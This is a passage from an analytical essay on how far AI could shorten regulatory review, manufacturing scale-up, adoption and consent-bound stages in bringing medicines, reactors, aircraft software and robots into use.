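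Wingrove and Abutaleb report, citing six sources and internal documents, that the FDA has shelved the programme. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and the council of political appointees that oversaw the reviews has stopped working. But the agency told BioSpace that work on the programme was "ongoing" (BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). The nine products still waiting may go back to reviews of 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

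Critics objected to the role of the appointees and to the unclear way the FDA chose drugs. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, told Wingrove and Abutaleb that many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews. For those drugs, the voucher saved about six months rather than ten, because the priority review goal was already eight months. A voucher also moves a drug to the front of the queue, so if the number of reviewers stays the same, other drugs may wait longer and the average wait may not improve.

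Suppose the FDA could do this for every drug. In the illustrative 12-year pipeline, cutting the review from 12 months to two would save 10 of 144 months, or about 7 percent. The whole pipeline would be only 1.07 times as fast.

That percentage would grow if AI sped up the earlier stages. With tenfold faster discovery and trials half as long, the same medicine would take 4.9 years, and cutting review from 12 months to two would save 17 percent of that. If Amodei's tenfold acceleration applied to each medicine, the whole process would have to take about 14 months. Today's standard review takes 12 months, so review could become the binding stage, though it isn't now.

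Even a small percentage reduction in time can matter a lot to patients. If a drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, approving it ten months earlier would prevent about 1,000 more. This is a good reason to shorten reviews, even if doing so does little to speed up medicine as a whole.

### Will regulators accept AI's predictions as evidence?

AI could save more time if regulators accepted its predictions in place of some experiments. The FDA has no general rule on when it will do so. *The future of AI regulation in drug development* explains that the agency tends to judge each case separately and to publish guidance that isn't legally binding. This lets the agency consider new methods without waiting for new rules, but it makes planning hard, because a company may have to decide to skip an experiment before it knows whether the agency will accept the prediction instead.

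In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI models that support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company should first state exactly what question the model answers, then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA wants more evidence that the model works when the risk is greater.

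One of the draft's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company might want to use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. Someone wrongly sent home could die, so the company would need strong evidence that the model is reliable. It would need much less if the model were only an additional check on something the laboratory also measures.

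This approach seems reasonable, but it makes the most useful predictions, the ones that replace a test completely, the hardest to get accepted. *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI* says regulators still lack guidance for drugs that rely on computational instead of experimental evidence. More detailed guidance would help, but for a new kind of drug, the patient data needed to check a prediction may not exist yet.

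### Nuclear reactors

Approval takes a larger share of the total time for a reactor than for a medicine. In March 2008, the American utility Southern applied for a licence to build and run two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the licence in February 2012, and the first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023. Licensing took 47 of the 184 months from application to commercial operation, about a quarter, not counting the separate approval of the reactor's design.

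In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. If the NRC had decided on Vogtle that quickly and construction had taken as long as it did, the first reactor would have started 29 months earlier, a saving of 16 percent. That is more than twice the saving from a two-month drug review, but construction would still have taken over 11 years.

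Recent reviews have been much shorter than Vogtle's. In May 2025, the NRC approved a new reactor design by NuScale just under two years after accepting the application. In December 2025, it finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. Both reviews began before the order, so the order can't explain all of the speed. TerraPower had applied only for permission to build the reactor, and it needs a second licence to run it.

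Repeating a design also speeds up review. The NRC took about two years to give Kairos Power a construction permit for its first test reactor, Hermes, but about 14 months for Hermes 2, which used much of the same technology, so reviewers could rely on what they had already checked. Companies could probably save more time by building the same reactor many times than by writing each new application faster.

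Reactor applications still require a lot of writing. NuScale's first design application ran to about 12,000 pages, and the company said it had spent more than $500 million preparing it. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use a Microsoft AI tool to draft the engineering and safety reports that applications need, with engineers checking the drafts. This could save months of work, but the tool only compiles analyses that people have already done. Somebody still has to show how the reactor would behave in an accident.

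In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for a small reactor because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the systems meant to prevent them. Better drafting might have made the gap obvious sooner, but it would not have supplied the missing information.

Critics worry that a fixed deadline will lead the NRC to approve designs it hasn't properly understood. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who has long criticised the industry's safety record, said the agency had rushed the TerraPower review. He objected in particular that the reactor lacks the usual containment building. The company argues that its design doesn't need one because it runs at low pressure. AI can help both sides find relevant studies, but resolving a disagreement like this depends mainly on physical evidence and on how much risk people are willing to accept.

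The order also told the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards. If reviews get shorter because the agency requires less, that gain is different from doing the same review more efficiently, and it isn't due to AI. It may still be worthwhile if the old requirements did little for safety.

### Aircraft

Much of the evidence that aircraft makers must give regulators comes from physical tests. A wing must hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds. Passengers must be able to leave a large airliner within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Computer models can reduce the number of tests, but only after the manufacturer has shown that the models predict test results well.

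Software poses a different problem. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence from flight testing alone, a company would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

Regulators look at how a company designed its aircraft software. Under the DO-178C standard, engineers list what the program must do, link every part of the code to an item on that list and test each part. For the most critical programs, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. AI can write many of the tests and keep track of the links, which should save a lot of tedious work. But if an AI tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the company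 has to show that the tool can be trusted.

The method works much worse if the software in the aircraft is a neural network. Such a network learns millions of numbers from examples, and engineers usually can't link any one of them to a requirement. They can test how the whole network behaves, but they face the three-billion-hour problem again.

One way round this is to have a simple conventional program monitor the network and take over whenever the network's output would be unsafe. Engineers can then certify the simple program to the highest standard. This works for some jobs, such as keeping an aircraft within a safe range of speeds. It is harder when the network's job is to recognise danger, such as another aircraft on camera, because the simple program may have no other way to detect the network's errors.

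### Will AI-written applications swamp reviewers?

If AI makes applications faster to write, regulators may get many more of them. Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year but receives 120. After five years, 100 are waiting, and approval takes longer than before because a new applicant has to wait an extra year for review to start.

Something similar has happened in software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, ended its cash rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026 because he and his colleagues had spent too much time on AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

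The drug approval process is much harder to flood with submissions. A false bug report is free to send, but a drug company must first run trials and pay the FDA's fee, and AI can't increase the number of trials just by writing faster. The FDA also collects more in fees when it receives more applications, so it can pay for more reviewers, although the vacancies suggest that hiring them may take a while.

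The risk is greater for smaller requests, because a company can use AI to write many more questions without running a trial. In the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA had 3,691 actions to complete on applications and other submissions that its review goals cover, and 12,770 on meetings, replies to companies and similar procedures.

Requests to start human trials are another weak point, since they need only laboratory and animal data, and AI may produce many more drug candidates. A company can normally begin 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. If requests doubled and the number of reviewers didn't, the wait might stay the same, but each request would get less attention. That could be worse than a queue because nobody would notice it.

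Applications may also get longer. Companies have a reason to include anything a reviewer might ask for, and AI lets them write extra pages with little effort. Regulators could respond with page limits, or by asking for data in a standard form that software can check. AI can also help reviewers. If it lets each reviewer handle 1.8 times as much work, the agency could keep up with an 80 percent increase in applications, provided the new ones are as easy to check as the old ones.

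### Do faster reviews miss more errors?

The FDA's experience with review deadlines since 1992 gives some reason for concern. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and serious new warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the finding. If it is right, the likely cause is that reviewers rushed to meet the deadline.

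A Canadian study, *How safe are new drugs?*, is more reassuring. It found that 4.2 percent of new drugs overall were later withdrawn, and that this share did not change between 1990 and 2009. The study suggests that review may still have become less strict, because reports of side effects rose much faster than prescriptions. But if regulators had got better at detecting harm, one would expect more withdrawals, so the unchanged share points to stricter review if anything. Withdrawals are also rare and slow, which makes them a crude measure of mistakes.

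Neither study involved AI. If the problem is a shortage of hours, AI that saves hours should reduce it, but a shorter deadline that uses up those savings would bring it back. Much also depends on whether the regulator cuts reading time or the evidence it requires. Faster reading can't make reviewers miss a harm that was too rare to appear in the trials, because nobody could have found it in the application, but accepting smaller trials or weaker tests can let more harms go undetected.

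The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator doesn't review a design closely enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and its staff did not fully understand a system that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which is probably more time than a longer review would have added.

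AI could make such failures more likely if reviewers come to depend on its summaries. Athni warns that reviewers may lose the skill to judge the original evidence, and that one mistake in a shared system like HALO could spread through many parts of a review. Checking the output also takes time, so unreliable AI could lengthen reviews.

AI could also catch errors that people miss, since it can read every page of an application and compare every figure. The FDA could test this with its own records by giving an AI system the original applications for drugs that later proved dangerous, mixed with applications for drugs that didn't, and counting how many real problems it flags and how many false alarms it raises. The test would have to hide the drugs' identities or use cases that aren't public, because the model's training data may show which drugs companies withdrew.

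## Manufacturing and adoption

A company with an approved product still has to make it in quantity, and customers still have to start using it. Either step can take years, even when nothing is left to invent.

### From prototype to factory

A laboratory can make a prototype by hand and throw away the failures, but a factory has to produce thousands of copies that all meet the same standard, at a price people will pay. In process development, engineers work out the conditions for every production step at full size, and how far each condition can drift before the product fails. They can't just multiply the laboratory recipe, because bigger equipment behaves differently. A tank ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the surface, so it loses heat much more slowly for its size. Cells growing in some parts of it may also run short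 of oxygen.

Engineers also have to raise the yield, the share of output that is good enough to sell. In the simplest model of chip-making,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.5, 61 percent of chips with an area of 1 square centimetre work, but only 5 percent of chips with an area of 6. Cutting D to 0.1 raises those yields to 90 and 55 percent. So a factory may be able to make a large chip long before it can make one profitably.

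Novavax's covid-19 vaccine shows how manufacturing can delay a medicine. In June 2021 the company reported that the vaccine was 90 percent effective in a trial of almost 30,000 people. The FDA authorised it 13 months later, in July 2022, whereas Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was authorised just over three weeks after its final trial results. Novavax grows a viral protein in moth cells and purifies it, and it had to show that factories in several countries all made the same product. It repeatedly postponed its application and filed only at the end of January 2022. Politico reported that some batches were about 70 percent pure when regulators wanted 90 percent, though Novavax said it was confident of the vaccine's quality. By the time the FDA authorised it, most American adults had already taken a rival's vaccine.

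AI might have helped Novavax find the source of its problems with fewer experiments. But each full-scale batch takes weeks, because the cells have to multiply before manufacturers can purify the protein. Outside an emergency, makers of biological medicines typically run about three successful full-scale batches in a row. Under an international guideline, they also need at least six months of storage data if they want a shelf life of more than six months. Heating the product speeds up its decay and gives an early indication of its shelf life, but it doesn't replace those data.

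Chip factories take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. It had already developed the process in Taiwan, so that time went into building, equipping and qualifying the factory. In 2023 TSMC blamed delays on a shortage of workers who could install the specialised equipment. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. Kumamoto makes less advanced chips, so the comparison is rough, but physical limits probably don't explain all of Arizona's extra time.

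| Delay | What takes the time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Process development | Design and experiments | The number of experiments |
| Plans and permits | Design and paperwork | Drawings and documents, but not public consultation |
| Construction | Building; concrete normally takes 28 days to reach its rated strength | Scheduling and mistakes |
| Equipment | Building and shipping; Nikkei reported waits of up to 18 months for chip-making machines in 2022 | Little, unless suppliers expand |
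| Qualification | Test batches, storage and inspection | Analysis and reports |
| Raising yield | Experiments; a silicon wafer spends about three months in the factory | The number of attempts |

If engineers need six three-month rounds of changes to fix a yield problem, AI that reduced this to two rounds would save a year, though it couldn't make each round much shorter. Real factories would gain less because they try many changes at once and measure wafers partway through.

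Factories for simpler products can be built much faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if funding were unlimited, but two years or more in most Western countries. Their best comparison is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. As with the start-up of clinical trials, such a large gap between countries suggests that much of the delay is institutional.

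### The industrial explosion

AI could remove more of this delay if it did the physical work too. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. At first, AI does the thinking and directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of machines could double about once a year with current physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. That last estimate relies partly on comparisons with living things, which show that fast copying is physically possible but not that anyone can build such machines.

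The tenfold increase has partial precedents. American production of fighter planes grew as much as 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, according to Denain and Rivière, and at that rate output rises tenfold in a little over two years. But the United States did this by converting car factories and moving resources from other industries, and a whole economy can't expand all at once that way.

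In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that an economy able to manufacture its own workers could double its output roughly every year with the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. He applies a technique from the mathematician John von Neumann to the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Extra factories are of little use today without workers to run them, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest nearly everything. If half of the output went to people instead of growth, it would double every 20 months.

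These rates apply to an economy that is already fully automated. Binder expects the first doubling of total production from today's economy to take several years, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

Binder also considers tasks that AI can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This is the ceiling of 1/(1 − p) from Amdahl's law, with p = 0.95. An economy that doubled every year would reach it in a little over four years, and he thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. But if people still had to do a quarter of the tasks, production could grow only fourfold, and the same economy would reach that ceiling in two years. Displaced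 workers would also need the right skills. Arizona was short of people who could install chip-making equipment, and a surplus of office workers would not have ended that shortage quickly.

### Will physical work stay hard to automate?

Roboticists have long noticed that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, and do well at things people find hard, such as algebra. This is called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to a model of economic growth. In the paper's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of thinking. In that example, machines can take over the thinking after 11.5 years, but the physical work only after 92 years.

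The example seems to contain a serious error. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can perform 10²² operations per second, then uses 10²² operations per year, which is about 32 million times less. With the capacity he cites and his other numbers unchanged, machines could take over the physical work after about six years. His broader result, that workers keep a share of income if machines can never do some essential physical task, doesn't depend on this calculation. But the model assumes, without evidence, that such tasks exist.

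Binder has a better argument on the other side. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later for underwater construction and surgery, so machines can do skilled physical work when the controller is competent. He infers that the bottleneck has been control rather than hardware, and that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This argument is fairly convincing about what robots could do, but less convincing about speed and cost. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only when nobody could be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than doing the work in person.

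### Robots in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, slightly more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 806,000 for 2029. This growth is steady but much slower than a doubling every year. Existing types of robot could also spread much further, since the world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026).

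Humanoid robots are a better test of the industrial explosion because they are meant to do many different jobs. The federation counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, and its secretary general said many of those went to research or to collecting training data for AI (The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). Numbers have risen quickly since, and the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026 (IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). The two counts aren't directly comparable. Denain and Rivière put total production in 2025 at about 16,000, which is probably a better starting point for measuring growth.

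Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint counted 22,000 in the first half of 2026, of which 33.6 percent went to entertainment, 27 percent to research and data collection, and 12.8 percent, or about 2,800, to manufacturing (El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026)). A rival firm put over 70 percent in "industrial and commercial applications" (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)). That category may include robots that greet visitors in shops and theme parks, so the counts don't necessarily conflict. Counterpoint said in December that factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

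The robots' performance also varies widely. UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said its factory humanoid was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker and that the company was aiming for 80 percent by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). Robots can already beat people at single tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker.

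Another company, Aitu, told Xinhua that its robots correctly separate pieces of one type of fabric 97 percent of the time. If making a garment took 20 steps, each with that success rate, only 54 percent of garments would be finished without a failure. Aitu's general manager said the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people. The company expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. That may be a good investment, but it is 13 times as long as the six weeks Binder calculates for a future robot that works as well as a person and runs around the clock.

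Even if much better robots arrived soon, factories would need time to build them. Denain and Rivière find that the precision gears in robot joints, called reducers, currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million robots would equal about 3 percent of the world's manufacturing employees, who number roughly 330 million based on the robotics federation's figures. These production estimates leave out robots that help build robots, so they describe how an industrial explosion might start rather than its eventual speed.

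### From approval to routine use

Before patients can routinely get an approved medicine, an insurer or health service usually has to agree to pay for it. Experts add it to treatment guidelines, hospitals stock it and train their staff, and doctors and patients have to trust it. If the treatment needs new equipment, a hospital may wait until the old equipment wears out. If scanners last ten years and hospitals replace them at an even rate, half of the scanners in use will still be the old kind after five years, even if every new one is the better kind.

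The payment step alone can take longer than regulatory review. The European Commission approves most new medicines for the whole EU at once, but each country decides separately whether to pay for them. EFPIA, the European drug industry's lobby group, wants governments to pay sooner. It reported in 2025 that patients waited an average of 578 days after approval, ranging from about four months in Germany to more than two years in Portugal. The science is the same in both countries, so most of the difference must come from budgets, negotiations and company strategy, including decisions to launch later in some countries.

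A cheap drug can spread slowly too. In 1982 a large American trial showed that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, reduced deaths among heart attack survivors from 9.8 to 7.2 percent over about two years. In 1996, when the organisation that accredits American health plans began publishing their rates of beta-blocker treatment, only about 62 percent of suitable patients in those plans received one. By 2005 the figure was over 90 percent. Publication may not have caused all of the rise, but doctors had known about the benefit for years, so a lack of information can't fully explain the delay.

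The often-cited figure of 17 years for research to reach patients is a poor estimate of how much time AI could save. It comes from a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who added up average delays from submitting a study to using its results. More than half of the total, 9.3 years, came from an estimate of how quickly doctors had adopted just nine procedures. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant found that studies of such delays use different start and end points, so their averages aren't comparable, and that these averages hide a lot of variation. Some delay is also useful, because early results can be wrong.

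Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, spread far faster. On 16 June 2020 researchers running a British trial announced that it cut deaths among covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third, and the National Health Service made it part of standard care the same day. The speed probably owed more to the emergency and to a single health service that could instruct every hospital at once than to hospitals already having the drug and doctors knowing how to use it, since both were also true of beta-blockers.

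### What AI can do for adopters

AI can teach staff to use a new product, answer their questions and write the software that connects it to a hospital's old systems. It can also remind a doctor about a treatment while the patient is in the room. Janice Kwan and colleagues (2020) combined 108 studies of computerised advice to clinicians and found that it raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Most of those systems were much simpler than today's AI, and some worked far better than the average. But even with a better explanation, a doctor needs time to read it and a reason to act on it.

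AI has less influence over budgets. When Gilead launched the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States in December 2013, a 12-week course cost $84,000. It cured most patients, yet many state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, paid for it only for patients with badly damaged livers. Better training would not have changed that. AI could help indirectly by making drugs cheaper to develop, but a company with a patent may keep the savings instead of cutting its price.

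Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adapt slowly also has some support outside medicine. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, discusses research on American firms which found that ideas had become no harder to find or to turn into growth, although growth had slowed across all firms. EIG suggests, as one of several possible causes, that ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, but the research didn't test this. If it is right, many more new ideas from AI would help the leading firms most. AI might also speed up the spread, because a company can copy a system that has learned a job, unlike an experienced employee.

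### Medicines, materials and programs

Clinical trials still limit how soon a typical new medicine reaches patients. Samsung Biologics, a contract manufacturer, built a large plant in about two years, from 2023 to 2025, and a company can prepare production while its trials run. Manufacturing then causes delays only when something goes wrong, as it did for Novavax. But if AI halved the length of trials, companies would have to order new plants before they knew whether the drug worked, or make patients wait while the plants were built.

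A new material usually doesn't have to be tested on patients, but it has to fit into another company's product and last as long as that product does. Akshaya Padhi, John Goodenough and colleagues described lithium iron phosphate as a battery material in 1997. By 2024 it accounted for nearly half of the world's electric-car battery market, according to the International Energy Agency. Manufacturing caused only part of the delay. The material conducted electricity poorly until researchers found ways to coat it and make smaller particles, patents restricted its use, and few people bought electric cars in the early years. If AI had proposed the same compound ten years earlier, those obstacles would have remained.

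Software needs no factory and takes seconds to copy, so human review and users' attention usually limit its adoption. Aircraft software is an exception, because certification can take longer than writing the code. AI models are another exception. A company can copy a model for almost nothing, but running it for millions of people requires chips from factories that take years to build.

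## Stages that may have to stay human

Some people argue that humans would still have to take part even if AI could do every task in a pipeline, and that this will keep innovation slow. Three claims support this view: only human bodies can supply the evidence that a treatment works, only the person who bears a risk can consent to it, and only people who answer for their decisions may decide for others. Better AI could weaken the first claim without weakening the other two. None of the three implies that a stage has to take long.

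### Evidence from human bodies

Simulated patients can already replace some experiments. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal tests for programs that control insulin pumps. Developers could try a program on hundreds of virtual patients and then go straight to human trials. This worked because researchers had measured in detail how people's bodies handle sugar and insulin. For a drug that acts in a new way, nobody has such measurements yet. Simulated control patients also can't reveal an unexpected harm from a new drug.

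So we need human bodies mainly to learn what is new about a treatment. As data from earlier patients accumulate, researchers may need fewer new patients, but it's hard to see how they could need none for a really new drug.

Language models can also answer surveys in place of people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces optimism about this to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave a model people's demographic details and reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. James Bisbee and colleagues later showed that such answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary, both in the whole population and within groups.

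*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with real respondents. Most of the models got the direction of every major effect right, which is enough for a pilot study. But the best model scored only 0.81 for overall realism, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary statistical model fitted to other people's answers and 0.89 for real answers from the same respondents. The paper concludes that its results don't support replacing a human sample.

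They also advise against using language models to decide how many people a study needs. That number rises with the square of the spread in people's answers. If simulated answers had half the real spread, a researcher who relied on them would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

Much better predictions would help with all of this, but they couldn't replace permission. Suppose a model could predict with 99 percent accuracy which patients would agree to join a trial, and researchers enrolled those patients without asking. One in 100 would be in the trial against their will, and the other 99 would have no chance to change their minds.

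### Consent

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, sets out ethical principles for medical research. It requires researchers to tell potential participants in plain language about a study's aims, methods, risks and funding, and about their right to withdraw. A doctor or another qualified person must make sure participants understand this information before asking for their consent. The principles also apply during public health emergencies, when there is strong pressure to move quickly.

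The Declaration isn't a law, but the US Common Rule binds most federally funded research. It requires researchers to start with a short explanation of the main reasons for and against joining, and to give people enough opportunity to discuss and consider the decision. Neither text sets a minimum number of days for this.

Valid consent requires a person who is able to decide, has the relevant information, understands it and is free from pressure. Usually only the person concerned can consent, but parents consent for young children and representatives for adults who can't decide. An ethics committee can also waive consent for some low-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable.

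AI might help in these exceptional cases. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted which treatment a patient would want only 68 percent of the time. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writing might do better. If it did, a family could use its prediction as evidence. But many patients may care who makes the decision as well as what it is, and would want their family to make it even if a model predicted their wishes better.

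For everyone else, AI can help mainly with information and understanding. Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, point out that the length and legal jargon of trial consent forms often keep people from understanding them. AI can make consent forms simpler. In one study covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms from 15 medical centres from university level (grade 13.9) to grade 8.9. But when a model simplified Korean forms for liver surgery, reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. None of the studies of AI-written or AI-edited forms in that part of the review showed that patients understood more.

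*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compares consent texts that a DeepSeek model and doctors wrote for the same 70 patients at a Beijing hospital. Three specialists, who didn't know which texts were AI-written, gave the AI texts a median score of 60 and the doctors' texts 50, but 27 percent of the AI texts contained invented information, compared with none of the doctors'. The doctors' texts came from ordinary patient records, so a carefully written form might have scored higher. The texts also covered consent to treatment, not research. For now, AI seems useful for writing a first draft that a doctor then checks.

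AI could also answer a patient's questions at any hour and in any language, then ask its own to check that the patient has understood. The main danger is that it could pressure patients to join, because a company that wants to fill its trial quickly has a reason to prefer a persuasive assistant.

### Deliberate-infection trials

In a deliberate-infection trial, or human challenge trial, volunteers accept more risk so that researchers can learn faster. Researchers typically vaccinate some of the volunteers, expose all the volunteers to the disease and count the infections in each group. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* describes these trials as generally quicker and cheaper than the usual early trials, because they can produce good data with fewer people.

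Suppose 35 of 50 unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease. In an ordinary trial where one person in 100 catches it over six months, researchers would need 3,500 unvaccinated people and half a year to see as many infections.

In 2016 the FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora mainly because of a challenge trial in which 134 volunteers drank cholera bacteria. The vaccine was 90 percent effective ten days after vaccination and 80 percent effective after three months. Deliberate infection meant researchers didn't have to wait for volunteers to catch cholera naturally, but they still needed safety trials, in which about 3,200 people took the vaccine, to check for side effects.

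Early in the covid-19 pandemic, proposals to infect volunteers split both scientists and the public, according to *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*. Supporters such as Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith argued that the risk to healthy young adults would be low and that an earlier vaccine could save many lives. Society also lets people take comparable risks for others, such as donating a kidney. From 2013 to 2022, about one in 10,000 living kidney donors in the United States died within 90 days of the operation.

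Opponents of deliberately infecting volunteers with covid-19 pointed out that researchers had traditionally used only infections that were mild or that a treatment could reliably stop before they became severe, and that doctors had no such treatment for covid-19 in early 2020. A volunteer's death could also have damaged trust in vaccines. And a vaccine that protects healthy 25-year-olds may not protect the elderly, who were in most danger.

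British researchers ran the first covid-19 challenge trial in March 2021, after regulators had already authorised several vaccines. They exposed 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 to the virus. About half became infected, and none fell seriously ill. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because even if one in ten infections caused serious illness, there would be about a 15 percent chance of seeing no serious cases among 18 infections. It isn't clear how much time an earlier decision to go ahead would have saved, since the researchers also had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose before they could test any vaccine.

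Challenge trials could become more valuable if AI produces many vaccine candidates, because a small challenge trial can show which candidates to test in a large trial. Researchers are extending challenge trials to people at higher risk. *Acceptability of advanced Controlled Human Infection Models* looks at a planned trial in Malawi that would expose people with HIV to pneumococcal bacteria. The results would apply better to those who most need a vaccine, but the volunteers would face more danger.

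A volunteer's consent doesn't make every level of danger acceptable. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers remain responsible for protecting volunteers who have consented. Supporters of challenge trials can fairly call this paternalistic when a well-informed adult wants to go ahead. But volunteers depend on researchers for nearly everything they know about the risk, which seems a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the volunteers. The case for these trials is strong when doctors can reliably treat the disease.

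### Decisions on behalf of others

A government can't get the consent of everyone a rule affects. American law instead requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, respond to the significant comments and explain the final decision. A court can strike a rule down if the agency's reasons don't connect the evidence to the decision. Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that writing out this reasoning can be complicated and slow, so agencies have an obvious use for AI.

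The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr began the debate over how much of this work an agency may hand over to AI. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argued that government use of AI fits well within existing law. Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and a machine-learning system needs an even more exact goal, which officials would have to choose. Courts also consider the risk of error when they decide whether a procedure is fair, so a more accurate algorithm could do better on that test than a human official.

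The next year, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* argued that an agency could be open enough by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. But it urged agencies to preserve ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

Their argument works best for algorithms that predict something specific, such as which factories are likely to break pollution limits. Language models raise another problem, because they can write good reasons for a decision made on other grounds. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, told Government Executive that a court may be unable to tell whether an agency really reasoned its way to the result (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Bridget Dooling, a law professor, adds that agencies don't disclose which rules AI helped to write, so people who might challenge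 the practice don't know where to look (Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*). She accepts that AI can help, but calls policy decisions "human terrain".

In December 2025 a presenter told staff at the US Department of Transportation that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reported. The department's top lawyer wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft within 30 days, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced in the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

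Government Executive also describes a case from 2025 in which AI judged individual grants. Staff of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion, which officials wanted to stop funding. They told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. The public learned of this only through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

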